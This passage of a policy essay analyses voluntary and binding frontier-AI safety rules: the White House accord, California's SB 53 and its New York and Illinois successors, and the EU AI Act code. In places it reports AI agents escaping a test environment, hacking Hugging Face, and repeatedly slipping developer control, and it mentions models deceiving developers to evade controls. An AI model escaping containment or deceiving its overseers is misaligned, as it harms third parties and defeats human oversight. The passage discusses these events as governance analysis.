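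A larger gap is that the external auditor checks whether a company's controls work "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A company with undemanding controls can pass easily, while one that sets itself a difficult standard may fail. Responsible Care's codes had a similar flaw. The accord also sets no maximum level of risk and doesn't require a company to delay or withdraw a model that fails an audit.

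Trump seemed doubtful about outside inspection. He told reporters that it was "very hard" for someone to get into the models because they are so complex. If he is right, an auditor will need a lot of time, expertise and access, and the accord leaves the auditor to negotiate all three with the company that hires it.

### "Believe", "should" and "committed"

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin finds that the accord fails the test US law sets for conditions on foreign investments that threaten national security. Those conditions must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. Martin was deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can impose them.

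Martin's main evidence is the accord's wording. The companies "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, and Martin says any government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove such a statement false. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies say that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". He considers the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

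The text is a little firmer than this suggests. In its last lines, the companies call the controls and audits critical and say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. Under the law on deceptive claims, a belief about what companies should do is hard to challenge, but a company that told customers it was committed to outside audits, and had no plans to hire an auditor, might have misled them. The case would still be difficult, because the accord contains no deadline and the company could say it hadn't hired an auditor yet.

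Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and spoke of "tremendous self-policing". He said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with any misuse of AI. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to compare what companies promise with what they do.

### What the accord does to the incentives

Outside auditors make it more likely that someone will notice a company cutting corners. Under the accord, however, they report to a committee of the company's own board. If their findings go no further, a company that fails an audit faces no penalty, so the greater chance of being caught doesn't deter it. If the company's founder controls the shareholder vote, the committee's members may also owe their seats to the person they are supposed to restrain.

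Publishing bad findings could penalize companies by damaging their reputations, but the damage would have to be large. In Han and colleagues' model, at a disaster risk of 0.5, exposure would have to cut the earnings of a company that cheats while its rival acts safely by about a third if every breach came to light, and by two thirds if only half did. Anthropic's reputation hardly suffered when it dropped its pledge to pause, although a company caught secretly breaking a promise might lose more than one that openly withdrew it.

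Martin looks at the same problem in terms of a company's budget. Money, staff and computing power spent on safety can't go into making models more capable. Moving them to safety pays only if the extra safety work brings in at least as much revenue as better models would have. A company with large losses badly needs its next model to sell. Anthropic, for example, lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, according to a leaked filing that Martin cites.

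Huang took the opposite view at the White House: "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety." If that were always true, companies would adopt the four layers for profit, without an accord. It is partly true, because business customers don't want an AI system that breaks into other companies' computers on their behalf. The signatories also say the audits will give customers confidence. If large buyers insist on audited models, the return on safety spending will rise. But customers have less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

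The accord could do more by changing what the companies believe about each other. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions depends on strong evidence about every one of them, which audits could supply. If there are four competitors, and the chance of getting such evidence about each rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the chance of getting it about all four rises from 41 to 81 per cent. So even a rule that nobody enforces could lead to restraint, at least where each company would rather be careful if the others were.

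This requires rivals to see one another's results. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations showed every plant's grade to all the chief executives at once, and the accord has no equivalent. The companies could agree to exchange findings at their regular meetings, though they would have to trust one another not to use them to win customers. They would also need to know what the auditors had found about developers outside the accord, including the Chinese ones that Trump is anxious to stay ahead of.

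These meetings may be the most useful part of the accord. Competition law limits what rivals can agree on, and Amodei had asked the government in September to waive it for work on safety. Martin thinks companies could plausibly read Trump's signature as a sign that federal officials wouldn't enforce the law against them. That is some reassurance, but a signature on a one-page pledge doesn't change the statute, and private parties can also sue under it.

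If the six companies agree on a common audit standard, it could acquire legal force without new legislation. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". In a negligence case, a plaintiff could argue that a developer failed to take reasonable care if it skipped audits its competitors considered critical. A developer that had passed such an audit would cite it in its defence. This gives the companies a reason to adopt a standard, but also to write one they already meet.

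### Preparing for a law or postponing it

The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Companies often keep voluntary rules because they expect something worse if they don't, so this sentence could make them more likely to keep to the accord, but only if they believe a law is coming.

In September 2026 companies had little reason to expect federal legislation. Duball reports that Trump still opposed it and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". On the day of the accord, a bill on safety reviews drew an objection in the Senate. A president's threat to legislate if companies break their commitments is weak when he has told them he opposes legislation.

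Supporters see the accord as the first stage of something stronger. Zuckerberg said after the meeting that "this is a start." Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step that charts a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The best argument for this view is that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier model well, so a statute written now might require a poor method. Voluntary audits would give auditors practice and show legislators what works. Companies that had already paid for audits might support a law requiring their competitors to pay for them too.

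Critics reply that self-regulation leaves the reasons for racing in place. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution made the general case shortly before the accord in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, where his concern was whether labs would make decisions in the public interest. After the signing, Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" could reduce the danger, because the public bears the consequences of the developers' decisions. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

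The record so far favours the critics. In 2023 the White House called its voluntary commitments a bridge to government action, and three years later companies were signing a shorter document with no federal statute in between. This shows that voluntary commitments aren't enough to bring about a law, though it doesn't prove that the first pledges delayed one, since a divided Congress might have passed nothing anyway.

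A few weeks before the accord, Liu asked whether Executive Order 14409 would become the foundation for statutes or a permanent substitute for them. Liu warned of "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". Liu's comparison of cybersecurity with privacy suggests that voluntary rules become binding when the government controls money that companies want.

By this standard, the June order has better prospects than the accord. Federal buyers could choose to buy only models that had gone through the review, and the ban on licensing probably wouldn't stop them, because a contract condition is not a permit to release a model. They could in principle require the four layers as well, but contracting officers would first have to know what counts as an independent auditor and an adequate control, and the accord defines neither. The cybersecurity framework was detailed enough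 for officials to reorganise annual audits around it, and the companies' promised standards would need to be as detailed.

### After the signing

The administration then created a body of its own. On 4 October, Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that the director of national intelligence would lead the group and that its members would include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group could give the accord the official audience it lacks if companies had to send it their auditors' reports, but the accord does not require them to.

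Some signatories have since taken further steps. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, but Amodei had been calling for slower development before he signed, so the accord may have had little to do with the pause. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles in Britain, another set of voluntary commitments.

Better evidence would be the names of each company's external auditor and board committee members, and an example of a release that the auditor or committee had delayed. The accord doesn't require companies to publish any of this, so a signatory could put all four layers in place, or none, without its rivals knowing.

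## California's frontier AI law and its successors in New York and Illinois

Nine months before the White House accord, California had turned one of the companies' voluntary practices into a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

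In the statute's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature called frameworks "an industry best practice" that the major developers had adopted voluntarily, but added that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. These findings are better evidence of hardening than similar wording in two documents would be, because the lawmakers named the practice they were making compulsory.

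Newsom had already vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have let the state sue developers for failing to take reasonable care against catastrophes. According to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 also lost safety and liability provisions before it passed. The remaining provisions largely required what the leading companies were already doing.

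### Who must do what

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but the clause on fines names only large developers.

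A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

A large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company before release. The statute doesn't set a minimum standard for any of the ten.

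| Practice | Before SB 53 | Large developers' duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Leading labs published one voluntarily | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Changes to the framework | Companies explained them if they wished | Publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Report on each new model | Leading labs published "system cards" | Publish one by the day of release, with the results of risk assessments |
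| Models used inside the company | No general duty to tell the state | Send the state a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | No specific duty to tell the state | Report within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Employees' warnings | General employment law | Provide an anonymous channel and don't punish safety staff who report a danger |

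The leading labs already published frameworks and system cards, so requiring them to do so added little burden. The new duties mostly concern information that a company would prefer to keep private.

Whistleblower protection may be the most useful of these, because a colleague is more likely than an official to notice a skipped test. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the new protection covers only staff responsible for dealing with the risk of serious incidents, and only their warnings to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company. An engineer who goes to a newspaper has to rely on other laws.

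### Trust but verify

The design comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose principle is "trust but verify". Developers know the technology best, so they write and publish their own rules. Officials then compare those rules with what developers report at each release and with information from employees and incident reports. If a large developer breaks its own rules or makes a misleading statement about following them, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

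This resembles the pledge system in Han and colleagues' model, which punishes developers only for breaking a pledge. SB 53 closes one gap in that system, because a large developer in California can't refuse to make a pledge. But every pledge in the model has the same content, while SB 53 lets the company decide what to pledge.

SB 53 therefore makes it riskier for a company to drop a promise quietly. Under the law on deceptive claims, an agency has to show that a company misled people, whereas under SB 53 it only has to show that the company failed to comply with its framework. A company can still drop a promise openly by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker version and explain the change afterwards. The report due at release would give the public some warning, because it must summarise the steps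 the company took under its framework.

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the binding document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later, it withdrew its pledge to pause by changing the voluntary policy.

Stelling and colleagues had already found that many promises in the frameworks were too vague to break. A duty to comply with the frameworks gives companies another reason to write vague promises, since California can punish a lab that breaks its promises but not one that promises too little.

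Verification is also weaker than the slogan implies, because SB 53 doesn't require an audit or let officials hold back a model. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no emergency provision. If officials learned that a catastrophe was imminent, they would have to find the authority to act elsewhere.

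### How much a $1 million fine matters

Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to a leaked figure, which is more than $1 million every two hours. If skipping a promised test gained it a tenth of one day's revenue, it would still profit after paying the maximum fine of $1 million. For a company only just large enough to fall under the law, that fine is about 18 hours' revenue.

In Han and colleagues' example, a fine has to reach about a sixth of the prize to deter cheating, even if it is certain to be imposed. By that ratio, the maximum fine of $1 million would deter cheating only in a race for up to $6 million. A developer could be fined for each of several violations, but it would take 46 maximum fines to reach 1 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

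The fine alone will hardly affect a leading lab's decisions, but a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to defend its conduct in public. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law, which follows the same design, to securities regulation, in which the state makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge it. Disclosure works better against dangers to a company's investors and customers, such as leaked data, than against dangers to other people.

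Disclosure could have a larger effect on what rivals believe about each other. A lab can now read its large American competitors' frameworks and see, at each release, what risks they assessed and how far they involved outsiders. Anthropic's conditional promises depend on this kind of evidence. But companies can redact trade secrets and security details, and reports on internal models and incidents go only to the state and are exempt from public records law, so a lab learns almost nothing from SB 53 about whether a rival is skimping on safety with an unreleased model.

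### The first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, is the main study of the law so far. It calls SB 53 a critical first step, valuable chiefly for producing evidence for later policy. California still has to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Ten months after the law took effect, Ziosi and colleagues were still discussing how detailed a framework should be, which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports.

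This is a sympathetic assessment. Singer and another contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, worked on the report that proposed the approach, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. A third contributor now works for the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

The number of incidents companies have reported is not yet public. The office's first annual summary, with anonymized and combined figures, and the attorney general's summary of employees' warnings are not due until January 2027.

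The definition of a reportable incident will probably keep the number of reports low. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

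The most alarming incident of the California law's first year came in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental models escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The law's main reporting rule may not have covered it. No deaths or injuries have been reported, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to tell California unless the models had deceived the company in the process.

LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws also don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the company must keep. Without records of what a model did, officials will have trouble finding out whether the company broke its framework.

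### Models below the threshold

Legislators chose 10^26 training operations as a rough sign that a model is among the most capable. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer, including some that had advanced the frontier.

SB 53 still applies to Anthropic. The law covers a company that has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold, and Kaplan said "most" models, not all. But Anthropic must publish a report at release and disclose incidents only for models above the threshold. For its other models, system cards are still soft law, and Anthropic could stop publishing them without breaking this part of the statute.

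The problem will get worse as training methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need a third as much computing power to reach a given level of ability. A model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train one year would take 10^26 the next and about 3 × 10^25 the year after, which is well below the threshold, but it would be no less dangerous. According to the Carnegie Endowment, critics of SB 1047 had already warned that a fixed threshold might miss small, efficient models while covering routine ones.

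Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders may assume the law covers a model when it doesn't. They can't easily check, because companies rarely publish the figure.

The legislature anticipated some of this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Companies can tell in advance whether they will cross a computing power threshold because they choose how much to use before training begins, whereas nobody knows a model's abilities until later. One solution would be to apply the duties to every leading model from a company above a certain size, regardless of how the company trained it. The department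 could recommend this change, but the legislature would have to pass it.

### What New York and Illinois added

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of July 2026 copy much of SB 53. They go further on deadlines, fines and, in Illinois, audits:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
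| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million per violation |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

New York also created an office for frontier AI within its Department of Financial Services. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help because a pattern of small failures might be visible only to someone who had seen all the reports.

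Faster reporting helps officials warn other possible victims, but it has little effect on the race. The larger fines would also have little effect, because even $3 million is less than six hours of Anthropic's revenue at 2025 levels.

The Illinois audit is a more important change. The auditor must know frontier safety well and have no financial conflict of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Each year the auditor assesses whether the company has substantially complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, and send both to the state. Under the White House accord, by contrast, the board might never share the auditor's findings.

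NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audit as a test of whether companies comply with their own standards, so a lab with low standards can still pass. But the audit makes a company that breaks its standards more likely to be caught, because the auditor comes every year, while an employee may never come forward. It also gives rivals evidence from someone other than the company, which could make conditional promises easier to keep.

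New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but according to the NYU centre it was removed during months of negotiation in which the industry had a lot of influence. The industry fought the Illinois bill too, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis of a national standard, under the name "reverse federalism". Leading labs already bear much of the cost of complying with such laws, so they gain if their competitors have to bear it too.

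The timing is less encouraging. If the 18-month race in Gan's model began in December 2026, it would end in June 2028, less than six months after the Illinois audit requirement takes effect.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three laws and concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The speed of change is a good reason not to write specific safety tests into a statute, but it doesn't explain the size of the fines, which a legislature could tie to revenue and not have to revise as the technology changes.

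The three states' laws may be enough to set a national standard. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) writes that the laws appear coordinated and expects companies to follow the strictest common rules instead of maintaining a different version for each state. If so, the Illinois audits would in practice cover labs across the country. In *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), KPMG also sees a possible "de facto" national standard but warns that federal preemption could undo it.

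### Safe harbours in Colorado and Texas

A safe harbour gives legal protection to companies that follow a standard, whereas SB 53 threatens companies with a penalty. Two states have built a safe harbour around the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Fryc explains in *Incentives or Obligations?* that Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies that use AI for important decisions to manage its risks in line with the NIST guide or a similar standard. It also gave companies that followed either one a defence if the attorney general sued. Texas offers this defence but does not require companies to follow a standard.

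The Texas law has been in force since January 2026. In Colorado, a state working group proposed a revision that removed every mention of outside standards from the act. A federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the act on 27 April 2026, about two months before it would have taken effect, according to the legal news digest *Law and Technology*. A company that had adopted the NIST guide to qualify for Colorado's defence had therefore spent money on protection it might never use.

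A safe harbour makes precautions more attractive because they reduce the company's legal risk as well as the danger. But it also gives the company less reason to do more than the standard requires. The NIST guide describes how to organise risk management but, like Responsible Care's codes, doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A court may therefore have to decide whether a company followed the guide in substance or only on paper.

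Neither Colorado's law nor Texas's has much to do with the race between frontier developers. Colorado's was mainly about discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending, and Texas's mainly forbids building or using AI for certain harmful purposes. Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would be more relevant to the race. They would protect developers from product liability claims if they test their systems according to industry best practice and send the attorney general a summary of the results. Such a law would protect these developers even if the industry's best practice were poor.

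SB 53 contains a small safe harbour for incident reporting. California can designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least as strict as its own. A company that opts in complies with California's reporting rule by following the federal one, and breaks California law if it fails to follow it. Otherwise unenforceable guidance would become binding on the companies that chose it. Obeying SB 53 gives a company no other protection, because the statute leaves its duties under other laws intact.

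### Published practice as evidence in court

One of those other laws is negligence. A person suing for negligence has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and harmed them by breaching it. Courts often decide what reasonable care required by looking at what others in the industry do. Fryc cites one American court that called evidence of industry standards "often highly probative" and another that admitted voluntary guidelines as evidence without treating them as conclusive.

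The frameworks that SB 53 and its successors require developers to publish can help a plaintiff who sues one of them. Competitors' frameworks show which precautions other labs found practical, and the company's own framework shows which it considered necessary. A careful lab can therefore raise the legal risk for a careless one by publishing what it does, which adds some legal pressure to Amodei's "Race to the Top."

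Common practice is a poor standard if the whole industry is racing, because every lab may be skipping the same precautions. Courts don't have to accept it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most tugs didn't have them. Following the industry's standards doesn't always protect a company from punitive damages either. Fryc cites a case in which a manufacturer met the standards but had resisted safer designs to save money.

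The hack of Hugging Face has led to the first large test. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. According to Bonta, OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

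Bonta's case relies partly on OpenAI's own rules. He alleges that the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. No court has ruled on these allegations. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified. This might persuade a court that judged OpenAI only by common practice, but the tugboat owners could have given a similar answer.

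The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes, so a violation of SB 53 could still support that claim. But the state's most prominent action against a frontier developer in SB 53's first year didn't depend on that act. Since neither claim is for negligence, the court may not have to decide what reasonable care requires of an AI lab. The separate class action over the hack might raise that question more directly.

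Bonta also wants a court order to stop OpenAI from running such risky tests. The order might slow the company while its rivals continued, which would matter far more than a fine. He complains that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. The state can hardly verify a company's conduct from that material.

An advantage of liability is that officials don't need to decide in advance which precautions are right, and the developer can choose the cheapest way to prevent an accident. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $10 billion caused $100 billion of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the loss, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest against the disasters that SB 53 was written to prevent. Victims would also have to show that a particular model caused the harm, using records that the company might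 not have kept.

### The case for state action

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, thinks the industry's calls for new rules should make people suspicious. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she notes that AI companies have asked for a regulator devoted to AI, preemption of state laws, and immunity from laws against collusion. She argues that all three would separate AI from the ordinary law that already applies to dangerous products. Bonta's lawsuit partly supports her, because he found existing laws to sue under, but it isn't yet clear whether they will work.

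Rubenstein argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026) that unless Congress acts, states have both a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens' safety and well-being. Three legislatures used that opening to pass similar laws within about a year, while Congress passed none. But the state laws are cautious, because they let each company choose its own level of safety.

A state could go further and set a minimum standard. Several of the leading American labs have their headquarters in California, and none would want to lose its customers there, so a minimum standard in California alone would bind most of the companies in the race. A foreign lab with no staff or customers in California could ignore it, and so could anyone who downloaded that lab's models and ran them elsewhere.

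## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union planned its voluntary and binding rules together, whereas the American states made existing voluntary practices compulsory. The EU's AI Act of 2024 states in general terms what developers of general-purpose models must do, and provides for a voluntary code of practice to fill in the details. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the code on 10 July 2025. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

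### Two levels of duty

The Act's basic duties cover general-purpose models on the EU market, roughly those trained with more than 10^23 computing operations. According to *Generally Speaking* (2025), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the developer must document how the model works, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, publish a summary of the training data and give businesses that build on the model the information they need.

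The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with systemic risk, meaning models that could do large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The AI Act's computing threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more of the efficient frontier models that Jared Kaplan described. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the Act's threshold will stay useful for about two years longer than California's. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it, which California's officials cannot do without new legislation.

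### How the code was written

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. If no adequate code was ready by August, the Commission could impose common rules. Companies that took part therefore knew that a failed negotiation wouldn't spare them regulation, whereas the signatories of the White House accord faced no such threat.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting in four working groups. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the three groups on systemic risk. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, including AI developers, academics, campaign groups and national authorities. The developers could argue for changes, but the experts wrote the text. Chemical companies, by contrast, wrote Responsible Care themselves.

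The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and finished the code ten weeks late. The final version has ten commitments on safety and security, down from 16 in the March draft. The list of risks that every company must examine shrank from six in the first draft to four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first draft's list also included large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. Automated research remains only as a capability for companies to consider when they look for risks, although it could speed up the race more than most capabilities.

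### From a framework to a release decision

The part of the code that matters for the race is the Safety and Security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to the following process:

1. It writes a safety framework, which sets out how it will assess risks and how much risk it will accept, and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
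2. Before a major decision, such as releasing a new model, it examines the four listed risks and looks for others.
3. It works out how each harm might come about and tests the model. Independent evaluators must test it too, unless the company can't find a qualified one or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied.
4. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the result with criteria that it set in advance. The criteria must be measurable and based on what the model can do.
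5. If a risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It releases the model only when every risk is acceptable.
6. It sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision and includes any available reports from outside evaluators.
7. After release, it watches for new dangers and reports serious incidents. A first report is due within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. Employees must be able to warn the authorities without retaliation.

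The code took the framework and the if-then link between a dangerous capability and a safeguard from the companies. The report in the sixth step resembles the system cards that leading labs already published. The experts also went beyond common practice. The code covers defining acceptable risk, looking for unknown dangers and assigning responsibility within the company, three areas in which Stelling and colleagues had given most companies very low scores.

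As under SB 53, the company still chooses how much risk is acceptable. Setting the criteria in advance makes them harder to relax just before a launch, but a company can choose lenient criteria from the start. The exemption for similarly safe models might also mean that a lab that releases frequent updates needs outside tests for only some of them, since a company usually has enough information to make the comparison only with its own models.

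Companies learn less about their rivals under the code than under California's law. A company has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only if its model may be riskier than comparable ones already available in the EU, and only as far as needed to deal with the risk. The AI Office therefore receives the evidence that Anthropic would need in order to keep its conditional promises, but Anthropic does not. The AI Office could, without revealing trade secrets, tell each lab whether its rivals had met their commitments, but the code doesn't require it to.

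### What a signature is worth

A company that signs the code may rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission tells developers that they "can rely on this chapter to comply". The chairs similarly call the code "a way of complying" with some of the Act's obligations, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the code.

A company that follows the code has good evidence that it complies with the Act, but the Commission doesn't have to presume that it does. The Act reserves this presumption of conformity for companies that follow harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The code is also a stopgap, since the Act allows companies to rely on it until a harmonised standard appears.

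A company that doesn't sign the code has the same duties, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must "demonstrate compliance through other means". The Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the code and explain the differences. It also warns that the company may receive more questions and more requests for access to its models.

Unlike in Han and colleagues' pledge model, a company that refuses to sign the code takes on extra work and gains no extra freedom. Signing may also reduce a company's fine, because the Commission must consider its commitments under the code when setting the amount.

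Most leading Western developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright chapter overreached. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Major Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, did not sign either.

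Meta and xAI signed the White House accord a year later. They may have found it easier to accept because nobody could enforce it, though it was also one page long and didn't mention copyright.

Even companies that had signed the code seem to have responded as enforcement approached. In March 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an official's complaint that larger developers were hesitant to share information, including the summary of training data that had been compulsory for new models since the previous August. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI publicly explained how its practices matched the code at the end of July, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Two episodes are weak evidence, but they fit the view that companies take a duty more seriously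 when someone can enforce it.

### Eleven days' revenue

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

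The largest possible fine for Anthropic would be $138 million, which is 3 per cent of the $4.6 billion in revenue reported for 2025. That is 138 times California's maximum for a single violation, but only about 11 days' revenue. Anthropic would gain more than the fine if breaking a rule let it release a model three weeks earlier and the release raised its revenue during those weeks by more than half of the 2025 level.

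In the pledge model, a fine that is sure to be imposed deters cheating if it is at least a sixth of the prize. A fine of $138 million would therefore deter cheating in a race for up to about $830 million. The reward for leading the AI industry is surely much larger. If the Commission caught only half of all violations, the limit would fall to about $415 million.

Because the fine depends on past turnover, it is weakest against fast-growing companies. If a lab's revenue triples in a year, 3 per cent of the previous year's revenue is 1 per cent of the current year's, or less than four days' worth. A lab that did only research and had no revenue could be fined at most €15 million. The largest technology companies face higher maximum fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Alphabet's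 turnover includes all its advertising revenue, so it could pay more than 60 times as much as Anthropic for the same violation.

Losing access to the EU market could matter more than a fine. In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If a lab earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a ban on all its models there would cost it as much as the maximum fine after 55 days, and the loss would keep growing. Customers might also switch permanently to a rival.

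A ban on a single model would be easier to avoid. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a company can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and switched to another. Labs replace their models every few months anyway, so a slow investigation could end with an order to withdraw a model that nobody uses any more.

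### The first four months of enforcement

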